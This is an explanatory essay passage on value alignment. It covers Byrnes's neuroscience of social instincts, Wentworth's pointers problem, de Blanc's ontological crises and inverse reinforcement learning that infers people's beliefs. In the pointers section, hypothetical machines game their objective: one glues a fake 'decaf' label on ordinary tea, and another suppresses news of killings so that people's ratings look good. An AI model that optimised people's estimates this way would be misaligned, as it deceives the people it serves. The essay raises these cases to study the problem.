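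Byrnes locates these parts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. Genes specify their circuits, which produce drives such as hunger and, he argues, the desire to be liked. One of his reasons is that he would be far more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help him more. As with Alice's cookies, the genes can't specify which patterns in the cortex will stand for Rita and her remark, so something else has to connect those patterns to the circuit.

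Byrnes's proposed solution combines crude inborn detectors, predictors that learn, control over attention, and a brief simulation of other people's feelings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint last updated in May 2026, calls the result a sketch. Byrnes is very sure of the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the other two parts, but he considers the specific social circuits he builds from them much more speculative.

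### Crude detectors

The brainstem has its own access to the senses. One part of it, the superior colliculus, receives signals from the eyes and reacts to simple patterns of blobs and movement, such as those made by a skittering spider. Detectors this simple make mistakes. A spider detector may fire at a centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.

Byrnes thinks nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, because the way they mate with, fight and look after one another differs from how they treat anything else. In people, these detectors would respond to faces, voices, touch or the way someone walks. He proposes that they all switch on one signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "this is about a person".

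Newborns behave as if they had such a detector. In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu moved simple drawings in front of 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face than to follow the same features scrambled. Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues repeated the finding in 1991 with babies in their first hour, and found that the preference faded in the second month. Newborns were about as interested in three blobs placed like eyes and a mouth as in a more realistic face. Johnson and Morton concluded that an inborn system outside the cortex turns the baby towards faces, and that the cortex then learns what faces look like from what the baby sees.

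Other researchers have replicated the preference, but they disagree about its cause. Turati, Simion and colleagues found that newborns prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half, even when they don't look like faces. The detector may therefore be even cruder than Johnson and Morton thought. It would still direct a baby to faces, since a newborn sees few other top-heavy shapes at close range.

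It is also hard to establish what newborns can do and which part of the brain is responsible. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* describes a decades-long dispute over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may just be responding to anything interesting. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control eye, head and limb movements at birth, and that researchers have often attributed to it what the brainstem does.

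### Tying a concept to a reaction

A detector responds only to what is present, but people also get nervous when told there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with "short-term predictors", most of which are in the striatum and amygdala. Each predictor receives many unlabelled signals from the cortex and learns to predict one inborn reaction, such as a racing heart. The brainstem produces the reaction, so it then supplies the correct answer.

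A simple version of this kind of learning changes the weight of every active pattern by

change = learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction)

Suppose a small child touches a hot kettle and flinches. The reaction has a strength of 1, the predictor's output was 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, so the kettle pattern's weight rises to 0.5. After a second burn it rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.75. From then on, anything that activates the pattern, including a warning that the kettle is hot, produces most of a flinch, because a prediction can trigger the reaction.

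This solves part of the grounding problem without anyone having to know which pattern stands for the kettle. The predictor finds a pattern that goes with pain, which is all the flinching circuit needs. In the same way, a predictor for the person signal could learn to switch on that signal at the thought of a friend in another town.

Songbirds provide some independent evidence that an inborn drive can depend on something learned. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account of Byrnes's theory, describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of the young bird's dopamine neurons, which help to control learning, respond to whether a note came closer to the memorised song. The genes can't contain that song, so this training signal must use the bird's memory of it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress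 the error signals.

### How a gosling finds its mother

Goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they see in a short period after hatching, which is normally their mother but can be a person or a box. This is filial imprinting. Byrnes suggests how it could work in his model, though he says he hasn't read the literature closely enough to know if he is right:

1. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the gosling's brainstem fires at something that looks roughly like a mother.
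2. The detector sends a correct answer to a predictor that the genes have set aside for this purpose. The predictor adjusts its weights so that whatever visual patterns are active will produce a high score for "mother".
3. When the period ends, the brainstem stops sending corrections, so the predictor keeps the weights it has.
4. The predictor's output travels along a fixed connection to inborn circuits, which reward the gosling for looking at its mother and staying close to her.

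The genes only need to specify a time, a crude detector and a connection, not what the mother looks like or which neurons will represent her.

Experiments on chicks support the idea that the detector and learner are separate. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues imprinted chicks on either a box or a stuffed hen. Damage to one area of the forebrain severely weakened the preference for the box but had much less effect on the preference for the hen. Chicks reared in the dark without seeing either object also came to prefer the hen. They responded mainly to its head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as much. These chicks therefore had an inborn preference for something roughly like a hen, and a separate system for learning about a particular object. The experiments don't show that the learner works as Byrnes describes. Eckhard Hess found that young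 birds imprinted more strongly if they had to run after the object, and Byrnes's four steps don't account for that.

A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out that the rest of the brain keeps learning after the predictor stops. If the patterns that represent the mother change, the predictor's old weights may no longer pick her out. Byrnes considered letting the predictor correct itself whenever it was more than 95% sure that it was looking at the mother. This might keep it accurate, but without an independent source of correct answers, it might also drift until it responded to noise. He suggested that an older goose might rely on other mechanisms. A program that kept learning after its designer had identified the variable for the person in the kitchen would have the same problem.

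### Attention and other people's feelings

In the example of the kettle, every active pattern gains weight. If the child was thinking about a song when they got burned, the song gains as much weight as the kettle. Byrnes thinks the brainstem reduces such errors by controlling attention and the rate of learning. When its detector responds to a spider, the brainstem turns the eyes towards the spider and forces the cortex to attend to what they see, which interrupts any daydream. The predictor learns only during this visual attention, so it connects the reaction to spiders rather than to the subject of the daydream, which in Byrnes's example is Taylor Swift.

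He uses the same method to explain how inborn circuits could react to another person's feelings. In his example, someone sees Zoe, who is stressed:

1. A detector fires, and the person signal comes on.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns attention away from the observer's own body.
3. The patterns for bodily feelings in the cortex no longer have to match the observer's own state. They settle into whatever fits the rest of the observer's thoughts, which are about Zoe, so the pattern for stress becomes active.
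4. A predictor has learned from the observer's own past that this pattern goes with stress, and it outputs "stress".
5. Because the person signal is on, inborn circuits treat this output as Zoe's feeling and not the observer's.

Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is faster than ordinary empathy, happens without effort, and may be just a learned association between Zoe and stress. It works only for feelings. The hypothalamus has signals for arousal, pain and goosebumps, but nothing in it represents saxophones, so it can't use the observer's thought of Zoe looking at one.

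The predictor in step 4 must not learn while attention is on Zoe. Suppose it produces a pain output of 0.3 when the observer sees someone else punched in the stomach. The observer isn't in pain, so the correct output is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output would drop to 0.15 after one such event and to less than 0.001 after ten. If learning stops whenever attention leaves the observer's own body, the output stays at 0.3. Meanwhile, a second predictor, which learns from what the observer sees, can learn that meetings with Zoe are stressful for the observer, perhaps because she is a tyrannical boss.

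The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a brain that learns what is rewarding for itself will naturally respond to other people's emotions as if they were its own. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He argues that feeling an emotion and seeing someone else feel it aren't very similar situations, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. The calculation above supports him if the brain can tell the two situations apart and keeps learning from both. If it can't tell them apart, some empathy could persist without a special mechanism.

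No experiment cited for the theory tests the simulation directly. Byrnes finds it plausible from introspection, and he can't think of another way to build most social instincts if the cortex learns from scratch. The second reason is weak for anyone who doubts that the cortex learns from scratch or can think of an alternative.

### From a feeling to a social drive

Byrnes then needs a circuit that turns another person's apparent feelings into a reward. A simplified version is

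reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Importance reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person. Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and displeasure counts as negative pleasure. If a friend has a friendliness of 1 and an importance of 0.5, a pleasure of −0.6 gives a reward of −0.3. For an enemy with a friendliness of −1 and the same importance, it gives a reward of +0.3.

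The circuit has different effects depending on whether the other person is thinking about the observer at the time. *Social drives 1* (2025) gives each combination a name:

| | The other person is thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward: wanting to be liked | Sympathy reward: wanting the friend to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation reward: wanting to pick a fight | Schadenfreude reward: wanting the enemy to suffer |

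Byrnes expects approval to be especially common because the person signal is strongest when someone makes eye contact or says hello, which is when that person is thinking about the observer. *Social drives 2* (2025) uses approval to explain why people follow the norms of those they admire.

He also uses approval reward to answer the question about Rita. His cortex works out that Rita is thinking of him with displeasure. His hypothalamus receives only the signals that the thought is about a person, that the person is displeased, and that she counts as a friend. It responds with a negative reward, without ever receiving a signal that means "she thinks I am stupid".

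Envy would need a different circuit. An early version of Byrnes's theory proposed one that gives a negative reward whenever someone else is happy and the observer isn't. When the child with one cookie looks at Alice, who has two, the person signal comes on. The child's learned model represents Alice as delighted, so a predictor trained on the child's own delight outputs "pleasure". The circuit compares this with the child's more modest satisfaction and produces a bad feeling. The same circuit would work for stickers, since nothing in it refers to cookies. But it would also react if Alice had earned her second cookie, so a sense of fairness would need something more.

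Byrnes now thinks envy may have been a very bad example. A child who sees Sally with a juice box starts thinking about juice and is frustrated at not having any. An empty shelf in a shop can produce the same frustration, so envy may not need a social circuit at all, even though an explanation based on one can seem convincing.

### Evidence from mice and rats

The evidence that the hypothalamus controls social behaviour is strong because researchers can switch small groups of neurons on or off in mice. In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in one small area of the hypothalamus in male mice. The mice attacked other males, females and an inflated glove. Silencing the area reduced fights between males. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated another group of neurons in virgin male mice, which often attack pups. The males stopped attacking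 and groomed the pups instead. Destroying these neurons impaired parenting in both sexes.

Asterisk also reports that Dulac's laboratory has identified neurons in the hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. A 2023 study it cites found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions in those regions and left the cortex to learn.

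These experiments show that inborn circuits can produce social behaviour, but they don't show how learned concepts connect to those circuits. Research on helping in rats comes closer to answering that. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free a trapped stranger of their own strain but not one of an unfamiliar strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they would free strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped its members but not their own kind. Which rats count as friends therefore depends at least partly on experience, as Byrnes's theory requires. But he points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that such results can be explained without his theory, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

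In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 2*, Steven Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and says testing it properly would require very large brain-mapping projects.

### Is the idea of an agent inborn?

Some researchers reject the premise that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists among them the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have "core knowledge" in areas that mattered in evolution, including objects and the minds of others. A lecture in *Developing Intelligence Mission*, a series from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, endorses her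 view that this knowledge "in some form seems to be built into our brains".

The two sides partly agree. Marcus (2018), who favours inborn knowledge, writes that no one on his side doubts that people are also born with machinery for learning. Byrnes accepts that the mouse brainstem has an inborn detector for approaching birds, connected directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run away. Locatello and colleagues' theorem gives both sides a reason to assume that something is built in, because a learner without suitable assumptions can't recover the separate factors behind what it sees. The two sides disagree about whether the brain has an inborn concept of an agent with goals, or only crude detectors and a good learning algorithm.

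Researchers in this debate often cite Amanda Woodward's experiments from 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest, and then the experimenter swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the original toy, as if the change of goal surprised them more than the change of movement. They showed no such pattern when a rod touched the toy. Six-month-olds reacted the same way to a hand but not to a mechanical claw, and five-month-olds showed a weaker form of the effect.

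The kitchen program needs to do something very similar. If someone swaps the tins and the person then reaches to a new place for the tea, the program has to infer that the goal is the same. Infants can do this before they can talk, so it doesn't require language.

But the experiments don't show that the ability is inborn. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn from, which implies nearly 7 million for a five-month-old. Experience with reaching also makes a difference. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds, who can't yet pick up toys reliably, sticky mittens that let them do so. Infants who used the mittens before watching someone else reach reacted to a change in that person's goal, but infants who watched first didn't. Defenders of core knowledge can reply that the mittens activated a concept that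 was already there. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues had also found in 1995 that 12-month-olds expect a plain circle to take the direct route to another circle once an obstacle has gone. A concept of goals that applies even to circles doesn't depend on recognising a human body, but 12-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn it.

The cortex appears to be flexible. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area then developed many of the properties of visual cortex. This supports the idea that the cortex uses a general learning algorithm, but the experiments concerned simple features such as the orientation of lines. A brain this flexible could still have an inborn concept of agents.

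A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* suggests that children may not need inborn detectors for agents. A child learns early that things fall unless something holds them up, but people's movements don't follow such simple rules, so the child could form a category for things that move unpredictably. Agents, unlike rocks, are seldom indifferent to children, so the child would also learn to distinguish those who bring good things from those who bring bad ones. Unpredictability alone isn't enough to identify agents, because a curtain in the breeze is hard to predict and a person who makes tea at seven each morning is easy to predict. The child would also have to notice, as in Orseau and colleagues' calculation, that a goal predicts some movements better than a simple rule does.

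Another commenter proposes a middle position, in which inborn responses to voices and eyes help an infant learn the concept of an agent. The child then builds on this to learn the concept of a member of their group, and eventually of a particular person such as Rita.

### A machine without inborn detectors

If Byrnes is right, training a world model on kitchen video won't make the machine care about anyone. But the designer may not have to supply a full definition of a person, because a crude detector might be enough to start learning. Asterisk describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that starts with a simple cue, which is one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is probably a hand, so the model uses the cue to learn what hands look like. If it also has an inborn face detector, it can learn where people are looking, because people tend to look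 towards hands. In the kitchen, the cue would pick out the person's hand when it lifted the kettle, without any labelled frames. It would also pick out a cat that knocked over a cup, and it wouldn't distinguish the person from a guest.

If Spelke and Tenenbaum are right, such crude cues may not be enough, and the designer would have to build in some concept of an agent that pursues goals. That would take more work in advance, but the designer would then know where this concept was in the machine and could write code that refers to it. The concepts of the particular person, the tea and the tins would still be learned and would still need grounding.

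If the first commenter is right, a good enough model will form an unlabelled variable for agents by itself. A child can give such a variable meaning through hunger, comfort and fear. A program that only predicts video has no such reactions, so someone else would have to identify which variable represents agents.

The program also lacks most of what the rest of Byrnes's mechanism requires. It has no feelings of its own for a predictor to learn from, so it has nothing to reuse when it sees someone who looks stressed. It can't reach for toys as the infants with the mittens did. A designer could give the program a robot body and artificial versions of pleasure and pain, but the simulation would then represent people's feelings in terms of the robot's own.

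Even a faithful copy of the mechanism wouldn't give a machine a list of what a person wants. The circuit registers that someone seems pleased, but not whether the cause is the tea, the quiet or a guest about to arrive. It also can't detect most of what people value, such as having no scorpions in their bedrooms, unless something makes them have feelings about it. *Social drives 1* notes that sympathy can lead people to want for others what they would like themselves, so a host who loves coffee may press it on a guest who would prefer tea.

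A drive to see people pleased can also go wrong when it works as designed. Byrnes notes that people can escape the discomfort of a friend's suffering by looking away, or by deciding that the friend is unimportant or an enemy. Sympathy alone would even give someone a motive to slip a mood-lifting drug into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, and he thinks approval reward is mostly what stops people from wanting to. The wrong things may also trigger the person signal, as when people feel sorry for a teddy bear.

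People learn a great deal about what others want, and in Byrnes's account the cortex does this learning. The drive gives them a reason to find out and rewards them when they get it right. A machine with the same drive would have a reason to learn whether the person in the kitchen likes tea, but it would still have to infer this from what the person did, and so would need assumptions about how people choose.

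## What if human goals are about things the machine's model does not contain?

A machine could correctly identify the person, their hands and every cup in the kitchen and still have no variable for what the person wants. For example, the person may want decaffeinated tea in the evening. They can want this because their own model of the world includes caffeine, but the overhead camera doesn't record it.

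John Wentworth described this difficulty in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*. A pointer here specifies which variable in a learned model a goal is about.

### Wanting the thing and not the estimate

Wentworth uses an idealised decision-maker to stand for a person. Their model of the world is a network of variables *X*, with arrows from causes to effects, and their utility function *u* depends on those variables. They choose the action *a* that maximises

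E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

where E is the average over everything they think might be the case, and do(*a*) means that they work out what would follow if they brought *a* about. Most of these variables are latent. People's eyes receive light, and from it they infer trees, cars and other people's moods, which are the things they care about.

The formula explains why someone can want a thing and not merely the belief that they have it. Suppose *u* is 1 if the evening cup is decaffeinated and 0 if it isn't, and shops label their tea correctly 95% of the time. A robot could buy a packet labelled "decaf", or it could glue a "decaf" label onto the ordinary packet in the cupboard. In both cases, the person will read the label and put the chance of decaffeinated tea at 0.95. But if someone describes the plans to them beforehand, they will value the first at 0.95 and the second at 0, because in their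 model relabelling tea doesn't remove its caffeine. A machine that maximised the person's later estimate would rate the plans equally, and would choose the glue if it were cheaper.

People may never find out whether they got what they wanted. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. They care whether the name is on the plaque, even though they would never know if the engraver left it off.

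People also don't need to work out how good the whole world is. If their utility is a sum of terms, one for each variable, and a choice affects only the third variable, they can compare the options by the third term alone. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. But such a value, like the wish to have no scorpion in the bedroom, may never show in what they do, even if they are perfectly rational and we know exactly how they choose.

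A machine designed to help such a person can use the person's model, which defines the things they value but may predict the world badly. Or it can use its own model, which predicts better but may not contain those things. Jacob Steinhardt had warned that errors in a machine's model can distort the values it infers. Wentworth thinks the problem is more fundamental, because designers can improve the machine's model but have no control over the person's.

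Many human concepts seem to match patterns in the world. Examining one tree tells you about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. In later work on "natural latents", Wentworth tries to define such patterns mathematically. Other concepts, such as a perpetual motion machine, probably match nothing in the world.

### Ranking pictures of possible worlds

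One might hope to avoid the problem by showing the person pictures of different worlds and asking which they prefer. Wentworth's example is a world in which a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person would hate this world, but unless the machine already knows that the killings matter, it has no reason to include them in the pictures. They will appear mainly when news reports do. With made-up numbers, the result might be:

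| World | Its value to the person | The score they give its pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No killings | 0 | 0 |
| Killings that reach the news | −100 | −100 |
| Killings that nobody reports | −100 | 0 |

A rule that subtracts 100 for news coverage and nothing for killings fits the scores perfectly. A machine that followed it would suppress the news. More pictures chosen in the same way would only confirm the rule. A program trained to report on hidden facts by imitating people's answers could have the same blind spot.

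Asking the person to rank the machine's actions instead would solve the problem of the glued label, as long as they understood what the glue was for. It works less well for complicated actions. People can't predict all the consequences of such an action, and their models may predict wrongly even when they have time to think. Some actions don't fit into their models at all. Wentworth's example is asking a premodern thinker to judge a plan that involves genetic engineering.

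### The person who cares about ghosts

A person might want ghosts to be happy even though ghosts don't exist. A machine can't achieve this goal by faking signs of happy ghosts, because the person wants the ghosts to really be happy. But improving the machine's model won't reveal any ghosts for it to help.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, whose earlier writing gave Wentworth the name of the problem, points out that this case is harmless so far, since there is nobody to make happy. He makes it harder in stages by imagining a community where nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts would think. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they would seem to lose their reasons for being honest. Even so, a machine that had inferred everything about a member's beliefs could also predict how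 that member would react to the news, and use that as a guide.

In Demski's last version, the person doesn't trust their own reaction. They know they would eventually find something else to believe, but they aren't confident that it would be anything good. Predicting the reaction accurately is then not enough, because the person would want help thinking the question through before anyone acted on the answer.

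Readers have questioned how common such cases are. One objected that someone who stops believing in ghosts will go on protecting their family, because most of what motivates them never depended on ghosts. Another suggested that a person who lights incense for the ghosts might also do it to fit in with their neighbours or because they like incense, in which case a helpful machine should perhaps go on lighting it. The person's behaviour before the discovery may fit all of these explanations equally well, just as white rabbits fit two meanings of "rabbit".

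The machine's model can also have several variables where people have one concept. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes several symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Demski imagines a machine that models all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. It might be better than any doctor at treating the symptoms, yet if people ask it to end depression, it isn't clear what it should aim for. It shouldn't aim to convince people that depression has been cured, and it would waste its knowledge if it used their simpler model.

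### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the related case of a single agent that replaces its own model. His agent starts with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its goal may no longer refer to anything. He calls this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid the crisis by having goals only about its own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy for it, as a label is for the tea.

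His method looks for a map *φ* that turns each state *s* of the new model into probabilities over the states *t* of the old one. The old utility function *U* then gives a new one:

*U*′(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*)

To choose *φ*, he adds a second map in the other direction and requires that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. A program translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The program also runs this test in reverse and compares the two models' predictions for the sensors. It searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement.

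A small case shows how this works. A robot's old model has two states for a cup of tea, cold and hot. Heating the cup makes it hot and waiting makes it cold, and the camera sees steam only above a hot cup. The person wants hot tea, so hot is worth 1 and cold is worth 0. The robot then learns that there is a third state, lukewarm. Heating now moves the cup up one step and waiting moves it down one step, and half of all lukewarm cups steam. The best map is:

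| | New state: cold | New state: lukewarm | New state: hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of old state "cold" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of old state "hot" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility carried over | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The values at the ends of the scale are as expected. But the value of 0.5 for lukewarm tea depends only on how cups heat, cool and steam, not on the person. With this value, the robot would rather serve lukewarm tea for certain than take a 40% chance of hot tea and a 60% chance of cold. Someone who dislikes lukewarm tea as much as cold would prefer the gamble. If the robot got a better camera that detected steam above 90% of lukewarm cups, the value would rise to nearly 0.9, although the tea and the person's taste had not changed.

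The method can also leave the person's preference completely undetermined. Suppose both models have one hidden state for decaffeinated tea and another for ordinary tea. Suppose also that each turns up in half of the cups whatever the robot does, and that the sensors can't tell them apart. A map between the models that swaps the two states fits exactly as well as one that doesn't, so the method can't distinguish the person's preference from its reverse.

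De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers there are five. The search found several maps, each better than any map close to it. The best of ten runs matched the two ends exactly and split the middle of the five locations almost equally between the middle two of the original four. The goal carries over because it concerns an end. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the middle location would have been worth 0.496.

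De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions, which is reasonable for one robot that replaces its model but not for a person and a machine.

### What counts as a better model

Demski doubts that translation is quite the right way to think about the problem. There may be no good translation, in which case he would want a system to notice and respond sensibly. A procedure like de Blanc's always returns its best map, however poor. Demski also asks what, from the person's point of view, would justify a translation.

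Demski answers that a machine's estimate is good if the person has reason to believe it tracks the truth. Agreement with the person's own estimate isn't the test, because gluing on the label would also produce agreement. People already trust others in this way. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who is also a trained philosopher and has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. You might trust this psychiatrist more than yourself to judge how depressed someone is, even if you couldn't follow the theory. In the kitchen example, a person who trusts a laboratory test for caffeine would want the robot to go by the test, even when it contradicts the label they have just read.

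This makes the right translation depend partly on the person's own standards. If depression isn't a separate thing in the world, no further fact about the world determines which detailed model captures it best, so people have to decide what they would accept as a more accurate account. In the same way, someone has to ask the person about lukewarm tea. The drawback of Demski's standard is that people can trust the wrong experts, and a machine judged by people's beliefs has a reason to change those beliefs. He considers having the machine always serve the person as they are now, before it has influenced them, but its goal would then change whenever they did. He suspects there is no perfect solution.

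A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* sketched a more formal answer. It starts from a coarse model in which the person's values are defined, and admits a more detailed model only if it comes with a map to the coarse one. Every admitted model therefore has a built-in interpretation, so nobody has to look for one after a crisis. But the coarse model can never change, so this would help with the lukewarm tea only if the coarse model already determined how to classify such a cup. The reviewer also asked how the machine could do better than the person if it adopts the person's starting beliefs and the person already acts almost as well as those beliefs allow. The suggested answer is that the machine has different sensors and actions, including the use of a computer.

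### Inferring what people think their actions do

These proposals all need the person's model, but nobody can write one down for a real person, so a machine would have to infer it from behaviour along with the goal. Economists have faced a similar task for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists try to recover both preferences and beliefs from people's choices. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. That is an easy case for grounding, because the travellers and the software both represent a journey in terms of roads and travel times.

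A false belief can look like an odd preference, as with the person who walks to a closed café. The belief may also be about what an action does. If someone presses the left-hand switch on a new kettle to boil the water, but that switch only keeps the water warm, ordinary IRL infers that they wanted warm water.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for such cases. They use the Boltzmann formula, but calculate the value of an action from the transitions the person believes in, *T*ᵦ, and not from the real ones:

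*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*ᵦ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)]

Here *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward, *γ* is the discount rate, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of carrying on from the next state. The beliefs and the reward are both unknown, so Reddy and colleagues infer them one at a time. They first watch the person do tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that best explain the person's actions. They then use those beliefs to infer the reward in a new task. The same beliefs have to explain several known tasks with different targets, because any behaviour in a single task would fit someone who believed that every action leads straight to the target.

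They tested this on a simulated user who moved around a seven-by-seven grid and was wrong about what the four direction buttons did. For example, pressing "left" might move the user down. Standard IRL failed to learn the user's rewards, but it learned them accurately when it used the inferred beliefs. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and the comparison shows how much the two-stage method relied on known rewards.

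They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their button presses made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then worked out where a player with that belief would expect each press to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

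The players clearly found the help useful, but this is only indirect evidence that the program had inferred their beliefs correctly. The craft also moved 30% more slowly with help, and the study did not test slowing the game without help. The program inferred only where the players were trying to go next, not what they wanted in the long run. The tests of reward inference used simulated users, and the models of belief in the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers.

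### Inferring what people have noticed

Someone may also leave part of the world out of their model. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

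The simplified version of a task that a person plans with is called a construal. Rane and colleagues propose inferring the construal *C* and the reward function *R* together:

P(*R*, *C* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

For example, suppose an observer watches Alice for three days. On the first day, she can enter the bakery from the street, and she does. On the other two days, she can reach it only through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant instead. Assume she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that the observer starts with no opinion about which she prefers or whether she notices unlocked buildings.

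| What Alice is like | Probability of what she did |
|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, notices unlocked buildings | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers the restaurant, notices them | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't notice them | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant, doesn't notice them | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who considers only the first two rows gives the bakery a probability of 0.009 / 0.09, or 10%. One who considers all four gives it 0.909 / 1.09, or 83%. The first day provides most of the evidence, because it is the only one on which Alice certainly had a choice. Without it, the second observer would put the bakery at 36%. An observer who models the construal therefore still needs days on which the person's behaviour depends on their taste.

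Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a machine can lose by ignoring construals:

*γR*ₘₐₓ / (1 − *γ*)² × *mismatch*

*R*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward, and the mismatch is the largest total difference between the real and the imagined probabilities of what an action leads to. Overlooking an unlocked door produces a mismatch of 2, because the person gives probability 1 to staying put when they would certainly get through. With *γ* = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 180. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 with these values, so the limit rules out no possible error, and only a test can show how large the error is in practice.

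The test used three grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had light-blue notches that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers preferred one goal or the other, and either noticed the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest of the four combinations, the walker preferred pink but didn't notice the notches, and reached pink in only one of the three grids. The program that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to this walker preferring yellow. The program that also inferred construals chose pink, which was correct. The two programs did about equally well on the walkers who noticed the notches.

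The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised they could use the notches, and whether they preferred pink. In the hardest case, 70% of participants got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, the participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint program and at 0.757 with those of the reward-only program.

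These correlations rest on only four data points each. The instructions also told participants that some people overlook the notches, and that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason about what someone else has noticed once they know what to look for, but not how they would have thought of the notches themselves. The program didn't have to generate either construal, because the researchers had built both into it. They say that such a simple model would clearly be insufficient in the real world.

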